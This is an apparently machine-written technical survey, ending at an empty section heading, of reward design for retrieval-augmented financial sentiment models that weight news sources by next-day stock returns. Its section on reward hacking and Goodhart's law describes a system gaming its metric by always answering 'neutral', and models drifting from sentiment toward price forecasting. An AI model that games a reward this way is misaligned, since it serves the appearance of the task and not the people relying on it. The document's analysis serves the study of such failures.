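# Stock returns as a reward for weighting the sources of a retrieval-augmented language model: methods and failure modes

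## What the system does and what its reward is supposed to measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and places them in a language model's prompt before the model answers. Finance researchers use it for sentiment analysis, which sorts news about a company into positive, neutral or negative, because a headline or a tweet often has too little context to be judged alone. A system that fetches from several outlets has to decide how much weight to give each one. One way is to compare the model's answer with the stock's return over the next day, then raise or lower the weights of the outlets that supplied the context. The return then acts as a reward, a score that a learning procedure tries to raise.

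Stock returns are an appealing reward because prices are available every trading day, for every listed company, at almost no cost, whereas human judgements of news are slow and expensive. But a return reflects many things, most of which have little to do with the news outlet.

### One headline through the loop

Zhao and Welsch (2024), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Instructions and Stock Market Feedback*, built such a system around Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The system draws on eight sources: Bloomberg, CNBC, Morningstar, Reddit, Seeking Alpha, The Wall Street Journal, Twitter and Yahoo Finance. Before the loop started, they fine-tuned the model on about 10,500 short financial texts labeled for sentiment.

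A headline then comes in with a company and a date. A program extracts its keywords, which form the query, and collects candidate documents from the outlets' own search interfaces, keeping those that match the stock and the date. Each candidate gets a score:

score = w × |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

Here X is the set of keywords in the headline, Y is the set in the document, and w is the source weight, which raises or lowers the score of every document from one source. The eight weights start equal and sum to 1, so each starts at 0.125. Suppose a headline has five keywords, of which a long Reddit post contains four and a long Bloomberg article contains three. At equal weights, the post scores 0.100 and the article 0.075, so the post ranks first. If Bloomberg's weight rises to 0.15 and Reddit's falls to 0.10, the post scores 0.080 and the article 0.090, so the article ranks first.

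The highest-scoring documents go into the prompt beside the headline, and the model answers "positive", "negative" or "neutral". A day later, the program looks up the stock's return and compares it with a neutral band, the range of returns treated as no meaningful move. "Positive" is correct if the return is above the band, "negative" if it is below, and "neutral" if it is inside. The program then slightly raises the weights of the outlets in the prompt if the answer was correct, or slightly lowers them if it was wrong.

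Zhao and Welsch also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In their version, the observations include the current weights, past accuracy and recent stock returns, and the action is a new set of eight weights. They tuned the weights on 20,000 dated headlines from 2018 to 2020. The tuning doesn't change the model's own parameters, but the same headline can get a different answer afterwards because it is paired with different documents.

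### Four things a designer may want

The target is what the designer wants, and the proxy is the measurable quantity that the program optimises instead. In this loop, the proxy is agreement between a one-word answer and the next day's return. The designer could be using it to stand in for at least four different targets.

The designer may want the sentiment a careful reader would find in the text. People can check that without stock prices by reading the headline and labeling it.

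The designer may instead want a forecast. Zhao and Welsch (2026) explicitly switched to this target in *Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval*. Their later system predicts a stock's residual return, the part left after removing the market's movement, over one, three and five days. They made the change because good news can fall short of expectations and investors may have anticipated bad news long before it appears.

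Profit after costs is another target, and a model can forecast well without achieving it. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model to classify the next day of the Bitcoin market as bullish, bearish or flat, with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. The trained model was more accurate than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading. A correct call earned the same reward on a quiet day as on a day when the price jumped, but trading profit depends heavily on the size of the price move.

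Last, the designer may want to know which outlets tell the truth. Outside finance, *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) scores each source on reliability, which is built up from users' feedback on the answers, and on usefulness, which is how much the model drew on the source's documents. Users can provide the feedback for the reliability score because they can often tell whether an answer is right. A stock return doesn't show whether an article was accurate. Zhao and Welsch acknowledge this in their 2026 paper, where "trust" means usefulness under market feedback and explicitly not factual truthfulness.

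Other work distinguishes less carefully between source credibility, headline sentiment and stock returns. In *Adaptive Financial Sentiment Analysis for NIFTY 50*, Chaithra, Kadimisetty and Mohan (2025) rebuilt the 2024 loop for India's main share index. They call the source weights "credibility" and derive the "sentiment" labels of their test headlines from next-day returns, so their results use one number for all three.

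The correct sentiment label for an accurate headline can be a bad forecast of the stock's return. In September 2026, the database company MongoDB beat every analyst estimate and raised its own forecasts, and its shares then fell 13.6% in one session. A careful reader would correctly label a headline reporting those results "positive". As a forecast for that session, the label would be badly wrong, and a trader who bought on it before the fall would have lost money. If the loop checked that answer against the session's return, it would take weight from every outlet in the prompt, including the accurate ones.

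The penalty can be partly defended. *MongoDB Beat Every Estimate and Raised Guidance, Then Lost 13.6%* (South, 2026) traced the fall to a single line in the earnings report that separated reported from actual earnings. An outlet that drew attention to that line would have deserved more weight, and the loop might have given it some. This defence works less well for Nvidia, which reported revenue about $3 billion above estimates in February 2026 and whose shares dropped more than 4% after the next open. Morningstar's *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat* pointed out that investors may have expected the result, since Nvidia's biggest customers had just raised their spending plans. An article could describe the quarter perfectly without giving any sign that the shares would fall.

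These are single cases, but the general link between sentiment and the next day's return is also weak. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026), in *FinSMART*, used an off-the-shelf language model to label the sentiment of articles from The Motley Fool and MarketWatch, then compared the labels with each stock's return minus that of the S&P 500. On the day of publication, the correlation was 0.41 for one outlet and 0.37 for the other. The correlation with the next day's return, which Zhao and Welsch (2024) used as a check on sentiment, was 0.03 for both, so sentiment accounted for roughly a thousandth of the variation in that return. Some of the same-day correlation probably arises because outlets write articles to explain moves that have already happened. Labels from human readers might also have produced somewhat different figures.

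### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the target. For example, a system could answer "neutral" to every headline. In Chaithra and colleagues' test set, 4,123 of 6,134 headlines are labeled neutral, so this system would score 67% without using any documents. Adding components to the reward may not solve the problem. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each one gives the policy something new to exploit.

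Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that further gains in it stop helping the target, or start to harm it. This can happen even if the system never exploits a loophole in the reward, because weights tuned for long enough on the same few years of returns will begin to fit chance patterns in those years.

Goodhart's law is the general observation behind both terms. *Trade-R1* (2026), a study of language models trained to select stocks, gives the usual version, which is that a proxy measure stops being reliable when it becomes the target.

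The boundary between reward hacking and objective mismatch is loose in practice. Jang and colleagues use both terms to describe their Bitcoin result. Objective mismatch seems the better description, since their model learned the task they gave it, but that task was a poor stand-in for profit.

### From training the model to training the weights

Researchers first proposed using the market reward to train the language model itself. In *FinGPT*, Yang, Liu and Wang (2023) suggested reinforcement learning on stock prices as a substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots such as ChatGPT on people's judgements of their answers. They argued that prices give an objective and quantifiable measure of how the market received the news, but they reported no experiment with the method. A second paper under the same name, *FinGPT* (2023), presented market feedback as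 "free annotations" in place of costly human ones. In both papers the price change replaced the sentiment label, and neither paper treated this as a change of target.

*What Teaches Robots to Walk, Teaches Them to Trade too* (Saqur, 2024) implements a version of this method and calls it reinforcement learning from market feedback. Its model predicts whether the market will rise, fall or stay neutral, and is corrected using the observed movement. In the same year, entrants to the FinRL Contest's *Task 2* had to tune a language model with market feedback so that it turned news into a signal for each stock. The organisers' test strategy bought the three stocks with the highest signals, bet against the three with the lowest and closed each position after three days. They judged entries on trading profit, using cumulative return and the ratio of winning to losing trades. *FinRLlama* (Grover, 2025)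 describes the winning entry, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

The rewards of 2025 used returns in finer detail. In *Structuring News, Shaping Alpha*, a language model sorts news events into categories, and a second model forecasts from those categories. The reward is the information coefficient, a correlation between the resulting features and market returns. *Trading-R1* (2025) scores a recommendation, from strong sell to strong buy, against the stock's return in excess of the market's. In 2026, Iacovides and colleagues rewarded a model directly for sentiment answers that matched the stock's move on the day of publication.

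Other work leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward to adjust another component. The 2026 study *When Valid Signals Fail* tunes the wording of the prompt, using correlation with returns as the reward. In 2024, Zhao and Welsch used the reward to choose the source weights. Their 2026 system keeps an off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 model frozen and stores the market's feedback in a source memory, a table of past successes and failures for each type of source. It uses this table to rerank the documents.

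### Does training only the weights keep sentiment safe?

At the end of their 2024 paper, Zhao and Welsch explained why they used the feedback to adjust the retrieval weights instead of rewarding the model's answers directly. They found it hard to design a reward for the answers because so many factors move the stock market, and even people struggle to say whether positive sentiment should go with a positive return in the near term. They also noted that a model rewarded on the sign of the return might learn only to predict the direction of prices from text and overlook the "genuine sentiment" in it. They wanted answers that both captured the sentiment and predicted the stock's movement.

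The evidence on whether direct training does this damage is limited and mixed. Saqur's model learned from market movements and reached 93% accuracy on Financial PhraseBank, a standard sentiment benchmark, against 57% for the Llama 2 chat model of similar size. On a second benchmark, FiQA, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.77, against 0.79 for the Llama 2 model. Saqur suggests that exposure to market news and practice in giving three-way answers may explain the gain on the first benchmark. Direct training therefore doesn't always do this damage. Iacovides and colleagues, who took the step that Zhao and Welsch had declined, judged their model by portfolio performance and by its rank correlation with returns. Neither measure tests whether the model still labels a text as a careful reader would.

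Using the reward to adjust the source weights instead of the model's parameters limits what the reward can change. FinSMART's training adjusts 13.6 million parameters, while the 2024 loop adjusts eight weights that must sum to 1, so only seven can vary freely. Adjusting them cannot make the model memorize that a certain phrase once preceded a rally or learn that "record revenue" is bad news.

The source weights can still change the answer by changing the context. Suppose that share prices often fell after good earnings in the training years, and that one outlet habitually added that the shares looked expensive. With that outlet's articles in the prompt, the model would answer "positive" less often, so its answers would match the returns more often and the outlet would gain weight. The model would read exactly as before, but its output would have drifted from the sentiment of the headline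 towards a forecast of the price. The reinforcement learning version has more ways to drift like this, because its policy also observes past returns and technical indicators. In principle, it could favour more negative outlets after a bad week and earn reward from the trend in prices, regardless of the news.

Training only the source weights therefore limits how far the system can drift from measuring sentiment to forecasting returns, but does not rule it out. Such drift can be tested for by scoring the tuned system on sentiment labels that do not come from prices. Zhao and Welsch did this in 2024 and accuracy rose, which is evidence against a large drift in their system. Chaithra and colleagues' test set cannot detect the drift because its labels come from returns, so a shift towards forecasting would look like an improvement.

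By 2026 Zhao and Welsch had stopped asking the model for sentiment. Their target was now the residual return, so predicting prices was the intended task. Another reason they kept the model frozen is that return labels are noisy, and training the model's parameters on them may teach it spurious word patterns. This applies whether the target is sentiment or the residual return.

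## Turning a stock return into a reward

To turn a price history into a reward, a designer has to decide which prices to compare, how far apart they should be, how much of the market's own movement to subtract, how small a move to treat as no move, and what reward to give each combination of answer and outcome. Researchers have made these choices very differently, as the table shows.

| Design | Return | Market movement removed | Neutral band | Payoff |
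|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Welsch, 2024 | Next day, open to open | None | One standard deviation | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong |
| Chaithra and colleagues | Next day, open to open | None | One 30-day standard deviation for labels, ±0.5% for the feedback rule | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong |
| Zhao and Welsch, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 days | Estimated for each stock | One standard deviation of the residual return | Correct or wrong, weighted by how rare the outcome is |
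| Iacovides and colleagues | Publication day | Index return subtracted | ±0.5% | +2, +0.1, −1 or −1.5 |
| *Trading-R1* | 3, 7 and 15 days combined | None | 15th to 53rd percentile | +1 down to −2.25 |

### When the clock starts

In 2024, Zhao and Welsch measured each day's return from one opening price to the next. For a headline dated day T, the return that decides the reward is

return = (open on day T+1 − open on day T) / open on day T

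The New York exchanges open at 9:30 a.m. If a headline appeared at 8 a.m. on day T, all the trading in the return period came after it. If it appeared at 3 p.m., five and a half hours of the period had already passed, so the "next-day" return includes price moves from before the news. Zhao and Welsch avoided this in their trading test by trading at the open and using only headlines from the previous 24 hours. They describe no such cut-off for the 20,000 headlines they used to tune the weights. Chaithra and colleagues also used opening prices and did not give the time of day of their headlines.

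A fixed cut-off removes the ambiguity. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses the 4 p.m. close to assign headlines to trading days. In their 2026 system, Zhao and Welsch hold headlines from trading hours until after that day's close, then start measuring the return. For headlines from evenings, weekends and holidays, they wait until the next time a trader could act on them. The drawback is that the reward excludes the hours just after publication, when most of the price reaction may occur.

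### Publication day or next day

Starting the return measurement late loses almost all of the signal in the data that Iacovides and colleagues used to design FinSMART. The correlation between sentiment and market-adjusted returns fell from about 0.4 to 0.03 after one day. On the publication day, stocks with positive Motley Fool articles beat stocks with negative ones by about 5.0 percentage points on average, and the gap for MarketWatch was 2.3 points. A day later, both gaps were 0.3 points.

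Other estimates of the next-day effect are small too. Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy found in 2008 that news one standard deviation more positive than usual predicted an extra return of 2.5 basis points (0.025%) the following day. *Time Variation in the News–Returns Relationship* confirms the pattern in newer data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* reports a larger effect, 0.21% for a one-step change in a language model's rating of a headline. However, that test covers years before the model's knowledge cut-off, and the signal was much stronger where the model had memorised how the stock moved.

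Suppose a stock's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, and "positive" means a return more than one standard deviation above the mean. With no news, the stock exceeds that threshold on 15.9% of days. News that adds 0.025% to the expected return raises this to 16.2%, and news that adds 0.21% raises it to about 18.5%. Even if a model interpreted every headline perfectly, more than four in five of its "positive" answers would therefore be marked wrong, and a next-day reward would penalize its sources each time.

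The publication day gives a much cleaner signal, but this is partly because some articles explain moves that have already happened. If a company's shares jump 8% at the open and an outlet publishes an explanation at noon, the article and the day's return are both positive, but the return came first. A one-day gap of 5 points is very large for S&P 500 companies, which suggests many of the articles were about stocks that had already jumped or dropped.

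This is a problem if the designer wants a forecast, because the reward then reinforces descriptions of past price moves. If the target is sentiment, an article that explains a jump is a reasonable training example, because its tone and the price move reflect the same news. The problem is worse for source weights than for FinSMART, which doesn't weight its sources. An outlet that specialises in explaining the day's biggest movers would gain weight under a same-day reward, even if its articles were useless for predicting the next day's returns.

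Iacovides and colleagues used same-day returns only in training and tested the model on next-day returns, so the test still measures how well the model predicts later returns. However, they did not train a second model on next-day returns, so we can't tell how much the choice of day contributed to their results.

Longer windows, such as the three-day and five-day ones that Zhao and Welsch added in 2026, give slow reactions time to appear. *Trading-R1* combines three windows into one signal:

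signal = 0.3 × R₃/V₃ + 0.5 × R₇/V₇ + 0.2 × R₁₅/V₁₅

Here R₃ is the three-day return of a smoothed price, V₃ is the recent volatility of that return, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The text describes these as forward returns, but the printed pseudo-code compares the current price with the price 3, 7 or 15 days earlier. If copied literally, the code would reward a model for recognising a rise already shown in its prompt, which includes the last 15 days of prices.

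Measuring the return over a longer window also adds noise. If daily returns are independent, a standard deviation of 2% over one day becomes about 4.5% over five, while a piece of news that moves the price once has the same effect in both windows. The feedback arrives later too. Five-day returns that start on consecutive days share four days of trading, so five correct answers in a row may all be due to a single price move.

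### Taking out the market's movement

With raw returns, a day when the whole market falls makes almost every "positive" answer wrong. The loop then penalizes every outlet that supplied context for those answers, whatever the articles contained. The tuning period in the 2024 study included the crash of March 2020.

Iacovides and colleagues subtract the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500:

excess return = stock return − index return

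This assumes that every stock moves one for one with the index. In 2026, Zhao and Welsch instead estimated how each stock usually moves with the market:

residual return = stock return − (a + b × market return)

z = residual return / its usual volatility

The slope b measures how strongly the stock responds to the market, and the intercept a removes its average drift. They estimate both separately for each window length, using a year of past returns that ends 20 trading days before the prediction. The gap keeps price moves just before the news out of the estimate. Their market return comes from QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, because their 89 stocks skew towards Nasdaq listings. They skip any case with fewer than 120 usable observations.

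Neither method isolates the effect of the news. If oil prices fall and every energy stock drops, an oil company's residual return will still be negative. Zhao and Welsch list sector rotation, liquidity and other events at the same company among the influences that remain in the residual return.

FinSMART adds a second condition. An outcome is positive only if the excess return is above 0.5% and the stock itself rose, and negative only if the excess return is below −0.5% and the stock fell. A stock that loses 1% while the index loses 3% is therefore neutral. The second condition makes sense for someone who only buys stocks, since they would have lost money on that stock. Iacovides and colleagues, however, tested the model with a portfolio that buys some stocks and shorts others, where the condition makes less sense because a stock that falls less than the rest is a good one to own.

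### How small a move counts as neutral

A neutral band can be a fixed percentage or a multiple of the stock's usual movement. In 2024, Zhao and Welsch set it at one standard deviation either side of the mean, which covers about 68% of days if returns follow a normal distribution. They don't specify a period for calculating the mean and standard deviation, so a builder has to choose one, and should use only past returns. Under the same normal assumption, a fixed band of ±0.5% covers 38% of days for a stock with a daily standard deviation of 1%, but only 13% if the standard deviation is 3%. With a fixed band, "neutral" is therefore rarely the right answer for volatile stocks, even when the news contains nothing important.

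Chaithra and colleagues used both kinds of band. They labeled their test headlines by comparing the next day's return with the mean and standard deviation of the previous 30 days:

- positive if return > mean + standard deviation
- negative if return < mean − standard deviation
- neutral otherwise

The rule that adjusts their source weights uses a band of ±0.5% instead, and does not penalise predictions when the return falls inside it. For a stock with a mean return of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5%, a rise of 1% counts as neutral in the test but as a rise in the feedback. An outlet whose context led the model to answer "neutral" would therefore lose weight for an answer that counts as correct in the test. Their reinforcement learning version takes its reward from the 30-day labels, so the two methods they compare learn from different definitions of a correct answer.

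The same price move can produce very different rewards under different designs. Suppose a stock rises 1.6% while its index rises 1.0%, and the model answers "positive". The stock usually moves 1.5 times as much as the index. Its returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 2%, or 1.3% after removing the part explained by the market.

- By the 2024 rule of Zhao and Welsch, the answer is wrong, because 1.6% is inside the band.
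- By Chaithra and colleagues' test labels, it is also wrong, but their feedback rule treats it as correct.
- By the 2026 rule of Zhao and Welsch, it is wrong, because the market explains 1.5 points of the rise and leaves only 0.1.
- By FinSMART's rule, it is correct and earns the top reward of +2 if the move came on the publication day, because the stock beat the index by 0.6 points.

*Trading-R1* sets its bands by percentile. The lowest 3% of each stock's signals are labelled "strong sell", the next 12% "sell", the next 38% "hold", the next 32% "buy" and the top 15% "strong buy". This guarantees a usable number of examples in each class. The tilt towards buying is deliberate, because the training set is mostly large companies whose shares have tended to rise. But the labels don't depend on the sign of the return, so in a long decline, a signal just above the 53rd percentile could reflect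 a loss and still be labelled "buy".

All of these bands have hard edges. A return just inside the band and one just outside it are almost the same event, yet the reward for "neutral" can flip from +1 to −1 between them. An earlier version of the Trading-R1 system, called Trading-R0, had a smoother rule for the excess return e and a band of width δ:

reward for "hold" = b × (1 − |e|/δ), if |e| ≤ δ

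"Hold" earns the maximum reward, b, when the stock exactly matches the market, nothing at the edge of the band, and a growing penalty beyond it. Correct buy and sell calls earn more for larger moves, up to a cap, minus a fixed trading cost. The team abandoned Trading-R0 because training was unstable, and they blamed this mainly on combining this reward with rewards for the answer's format. Trading-R0's failure is therefore weak evidence against the smoother band.

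### What each outcome earns

The simplest payoff is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It treats all errors alike, and when most outcomes are neutral it makes caution profitable. FinSMART's payoffs are meant to prevent this:

- +2.0 for a correct "positive" or "negative"
- +0.1 for a correct "neutral"
- −1.5 for calling the opposite direction
- −1.0 for missing a real move or calling one that did not happen

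In the test period of Zhao and Welsch's 2026 study, 17.8% of one-day outcomes were positive, 64.8% were neutral and 17.4% were negative. On these outcomes, always answering "neutral" averages 0.648 − 0.352 = +0.30 per case under the simple payoff and 0.648 × 0.1 − 0.352 × 1.0 = −0.29 under FinSMART's payoffs. The table gives the same calculation for every constant answer. Its last column uses the class weights from the 2026 study.

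| Constant answer | +1 or −1 | FinSMART's payoffs | Class-weighted +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.64 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Neutral | +0.30 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Negative | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.34 |

"Neutral" is still the best constant answer under FinSMART's payoffs, but it now loses money, so the model has more reason to look for real moves. How much evidence should it need before it calls one? A "positive" answer has a higher expected reward than "neutral" when

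3 × P(positive) > 1.1 × P(neutral) + 0.5 × P(negative)

If the probability of a neutral outcome is 0.6, "positive" has a higher average payoff than "neutral" once the probability of a positive outcome passes about 0.25. With probabilities of 0.25 positive, 0.60 neutral and 0.15 negative, "positive" averages −0.325 and "neutral" −0.34, even though "positive" is wrong three times out of four. Under the simple payoff, "neutral" would average +0.20 and "positive" −0.50. A payoff that corrects excess caution can therefore lead the model to predict "positive" or "negative" too often.

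FinSMART's training method, group relative policy optimisation, can remove differences in the size of rewards. For each article, the model produces eight answers. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers are "positive" and four are "neutral". If the stock rose, the "positive" answers receive +2 and the "neutral" ones −1. If the outcome was neutral, the "positive" answers receive −1 and the "neutral" ones +0.1. After the division, the better answers score +1 and the worse ones −1 in both cases, although the original gaps were 3.0 and 1.1.

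When the outcome is neutral, only two rewards are possible, so the division removes the effect of their sizes. Raising the reward for a correct "neutral" from +0.1 to +1 or +10 would leave the training update unchanged. In groups that mix only "positive" and "neutral" answers, training favours "positive" only when the probability of a real rise is above 0.5, instead of about 0.25. The sizes matter only if a group contains all three answers and the stock made a real move. The stated rewards are therefore a poor guide to how readily the trained model will predict a move.

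*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem outside finance. After the division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 can look much like rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The paper proposes subtracting the average without dividing, which led to faster improvement and a higher peak in a diagnostic run. For FinSMART, this would restore the intended payoffs, along with their low threshold for predicting a move.

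In their 2026 system, Zhao and Welsch left the payoffs alone and changed how much each case counts. They multiply the feedback by

weight = 1 / (3 × share of that outcome in the validation data)

In the validation year, 18.4% of one-day returns were positive, 63.7% neutral and 17.9% negative, so the weights are about 1.81, 0.52 and 1.86. A positive or negative case therefore counts about three and a half times as much as a neutral one. With these weights, always answering "positive", always answering "neutral" and always answering "negative" are almost equally bad, as the table shows.

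Class weights discourage caution more than FinSMART's printed payoffs do. With a neutral probability of 0.6, "positive" has a higher expected reward than "neutral" once its own probability passes about 0.17. The other two probabilities add up to 0.4, so at least one of them must be 0.2 or more, and "neutral" never has the highest expected reward. The frozen language model can't learn to exploit this, but the retrieval can still drift, because the feedback will favour types of source that accompany bolder answers.

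*Trading-R1* uses five answers and a table of 25 payoffs. An answer that matches the label exactly earns +1, and one with the right direction but the wrong strength earns +0.75. "Hold" earns −1.0 or −1.5 when the label was a buy or a sell, and an answer in the opposite direction earns between −1.25 and −2.25. According to the text, false buy signals should be penalized more because markets fall faster than they rise, so a "strong buy" earns −2.25 when the label was "strong sell". The printed table instead gives that penalty to a "strong sell" when the label was "strong buy".

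The difference changes how much reward the model gets for always giving the same answer. With the intended label shares and the table as printed, always answering "buy" earns about −0.06 and always answering "hold" earns −0.33. With rows and columns swapped, which would match the text on the false "strong buy", the two earn −0.19 and −0.18. A builder who copies such a table should calculate these constant scores first, because they show which answer the reward favours when the model ignores its input.

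None of the payoffs in the opening table depend on the exact size of the move within a class, which is how the Bitcoin model of Jang and colleagues became more accurate and less profitable. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, dropped the classes and asked the model for a percentage. For a forecast p and an actual return y, the reward is

reward = 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|), if p and y have the same sign

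and zero otherwise. If the stock rises 5%, a forecast of +3% earns 0.75, a forecast of +0.5% earns 0.18 and a forecast of −1% earns nothing. The window runs from 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast of zero also earns nothing, so the model loses nothing by guessing a direction.

The models may be part of the trouble with excess calls. Before any training on this reward, the language models that Guo and colleagues tested predicted gains in 69% to 76% of cases, although only 51% of the returns were positive. Training reduced this bias and raised the smaller model's average score from 24.0 to 47.0 out of 100, but about 85% of that gain came from better-sized forecasts. The share of forecasts with the correct direction rose only from 65% to 72%. Multiplying the untrained model's forecasts by a constant raised its score to 31.6. A reward that combines direction and size can improve a lot through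 whichever is easier to improve, so a builder should report the two separately. The researchers also selected the cases behind these scores knowing the outcomes, because the available evidence pointed the right way. On all the candidate cases from the latest test period, the smaller model scored 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple rule that follows the recent price trend.

### How FinSMART performed

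Iacovides and colleagues trained FinSMART on about 30,000 articles published between February 2015 and the end of 2018. They filtered the articles heavily, keeping one only if a program that recognises company names was at least 98% confident about which company it concerned, and if the untrained model's most likely next word was one of the three sentiment labels. The second filter removes articles without a clear opinion, for which the reward would be noisiest.

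They tested the model on roughly 325,000 articles from January 2019 to June 2021. Each day, they ranked companies by the strength of the model's sentiment, bought the top 35% at the next morning's open, bet against the bottom 35%, and closed every position a day later. They mainly compared the model with FinDPO, the same team's earlier model, which has the same base but was trained on human sentiment labels.

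| | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | Rank correlation with next-day returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 69.3% | 1.09 | n/a |
| FinDPO | 109.8% | 1.12 | 0.053 |
| FinSMART | 264.9% | 1.97 | 0.061 |
| FinSMART, retrained every six months | 406.2% | 2.41 | 0.065 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility. FinSMART's cumulative return was 141% higher than FinDPO's, although the paper's abstract reports a 220% improvement. The rank correlation rose by much less, from 0.053 to 0.061. It is the most direct test of whether a same-day reward helps with next-day returns, and it suggests a small benefit. Because the portfolio uses rankings instead of the three labels, its results would not show whether the model predicts positive or negative too often.

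The returns exclude trading costs, which matter a great deal for a portfolio that changes every day. FinSMART's total return works out to about 0.42% per trading day. If the portfolio replaced all its holdings daily, it would make four sets of trades, two for the stocks it buys and two for those it bets against. At 10 basis points per trade, the rate Zhao and Welsch assumed in 2024, trading would cost about 0.40% a day, nearly all of the profit. The real cost would be lower because some stocks would stay in the portfolio from one day to the next. FinDPO earned only about 0.17% a day before costs and would probably have lost money at 10 basis points per trade.

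A market reward makes retraining easy, because new articles can be labeled as soon as the trading day ends. Iacovides and colleagues retrained the model every six months on all the articles available up to that point, and every measure improved. They interpret this as adaptation to changing markets, but the test period contained about ten times as many articles as the original training set, so the retrained models probably also had far more data. A fairer comparison would hold the number of articles fixed and change only their dates. They also found that retraining helped more in periods that added more articles, with a correlation of 0.72, which fits the simpler explanation that more data helped. With only four retrained models, however, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

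## Updating the source weights

After using the stock return to mark an answer right or wrong, the program has to adjust retrieval accordingly. Depending on the scoring formula, the same change in a weight can reorder many documents or none.

### How a weight enters the ranking

| Design | Score of a document |
|---|---|
| Zhao and Welsch, 2024 | weight × keyword overlap |
| Chaithra and colleagues | weight × cosine similarity |
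| Zhao and Welsch, 2026 | relevance + an adjustment of at most ±0.06 |

Zhao and Welsch (2024) used a keyword formula called the weighted overlap coefficient. It multiplies a document's overlap by its source's weight, so only the ratio between weights affects the ranking. If outlet A has a weight of 0.162 and outlet B has 0.103, a document from B needs 57% more overlap to score the same as one from A. Dividing all the weights by their sum leaves the ranking unchanged.

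A headline with five keywords can share only zero to five of them with a long article, so ties in keyword overlap are common. After one correct answer, an outlet has a weight of 0.1251 against 0.1250 for the rest and wins every tie. It gains its next advantage when its weight reaches 1.25 times another outlet's, which lets four shared keywords score as high as five. That takes about 310 net correct answers, so the first update can affect retrieval more than the next few hundred.

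The formula also favours short texts, because it divides by the size of the smaller keyword set. A tweet whose two keywords both appear in the headline has an overlap of 1, while a long Bloomberg article with four of the headline's five keywords has an overlap of 0.8. The article ranks first only if Twitter's weight is below 80% of Bloomberg's. A low learned weight for Twitter may therefore partly correct for text length, which would make it a poorer measure of Twitter's usefulness.

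Chaithra and colleagues compare sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and multiply their cosine similarity by the source weight. Ties are rare, but a difference in weights can easily outweigh a difference in similarity. With the weights above, a document from A with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.097, while one from B with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.093. Cosine similarity can also be negative, in which case a lower weight raises the score. Discarding such documents before multiplying avoids this problem.

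Both systems tend to pick documents that share the headline's tone. Zhao and Welsch remove neutral words before matching, and Chaithra and colleagues filter the documents using cues in the headline such as "gain" or "fall". When the retrieved documents mostly agree with the headline, the source weights have less effect on the answer.

Zhao and Welsch (2026) add the source adjustment to a document's relevance score instead of multiplying the score by it. Their system gives each of up to 20 candidate documents a relevance score between 0 and 1, the average of a keyword score and an embedding similarity. It then adds the adjustments and puts the top five documents in the prompt. Two adjustments can differ by at most 0.12, so source history can change the order of two documents only when their relevance scores are close. A document with a relevance of 0.60, for example, can never rank above one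 with 0.90.

### The direct rule

The direct rule adds 0.0001 to the weight of each source used for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0001 for a wrong one. Zhao and Welsch's 2024 program totals these changes over a batch of headlines, sets any negative weight to zero, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose eight sources each start with a weight of 0.125. The program uses source A and source B 2,000 times each and never uses the other six. Its answers are right 60% of the time with A and 45% of the time with B.

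| Source | Right minus wrong | Before renormalising | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +400 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| B | −200 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0.125 | 0.123 |

The unused sources lose a little weight even though the program has gained no information about them. Renormalising after every batch instead of once at the end gives almost the same figures.

The expected change for a source used n times with accuracy p, before renormalising, is

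change = 0.0001 × n × (2p − 1)

Under this formula, the break-even accuracy is 50%, however difficult the task. If the whole system is right 45% of the time, every source it uses tends to lose weight, even those that do better than average at 48%. Subtracting the system's average accuracy from each result would fix this.

The weight also depends on how often the program uses a source. A source used 2,000 times at 60% accuracy gains 0.040, while one used 200 times at 80% gains 0.012. To measure quality, a builder should divide the gain by the number of uses, with some allowance for small samples.

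When all eight sources supply documents for the same answer, the result doesn't show which source was better, but renormalisation still changes the gaps between their weights. If the answer is correct, every weight rises by the same amount, and dividing by the larger sum pulls the weights towards equality. If the answer is wrong, every weight falls by the same amount, and dividing by the smaller sum pushes them apart.

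A floor of zero can permanently exclude a source. If its weight reaches zero, all its documents score zero, so they rarely or never enter a prompt, and its weight can't recover unless they do. Chaithra and colleagues retrieve only from sources with non-zero weights, so under their version of the rule a source that reaches zero is certain to stay excluded. A small positive floor, such as 0.01, avoids this.

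Chaithra and colleagues use the same step of 0.0001 but renormalise after every update. They also start from unequal weights, which they say reflect editorial reliability, popularity and market coverage. Business Standard starts at 15.23% and NDTV Profit at 14.80%. The ratio between these weights is almost exactly the ratio between the two outlets' headline counts in the retrieval collection, 1,031 and 1,002, so the weights may mostly reflect volume. Because the steps are small, a starting difference like this can persist through hundreds of updates.

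### Proximal policy optimisation

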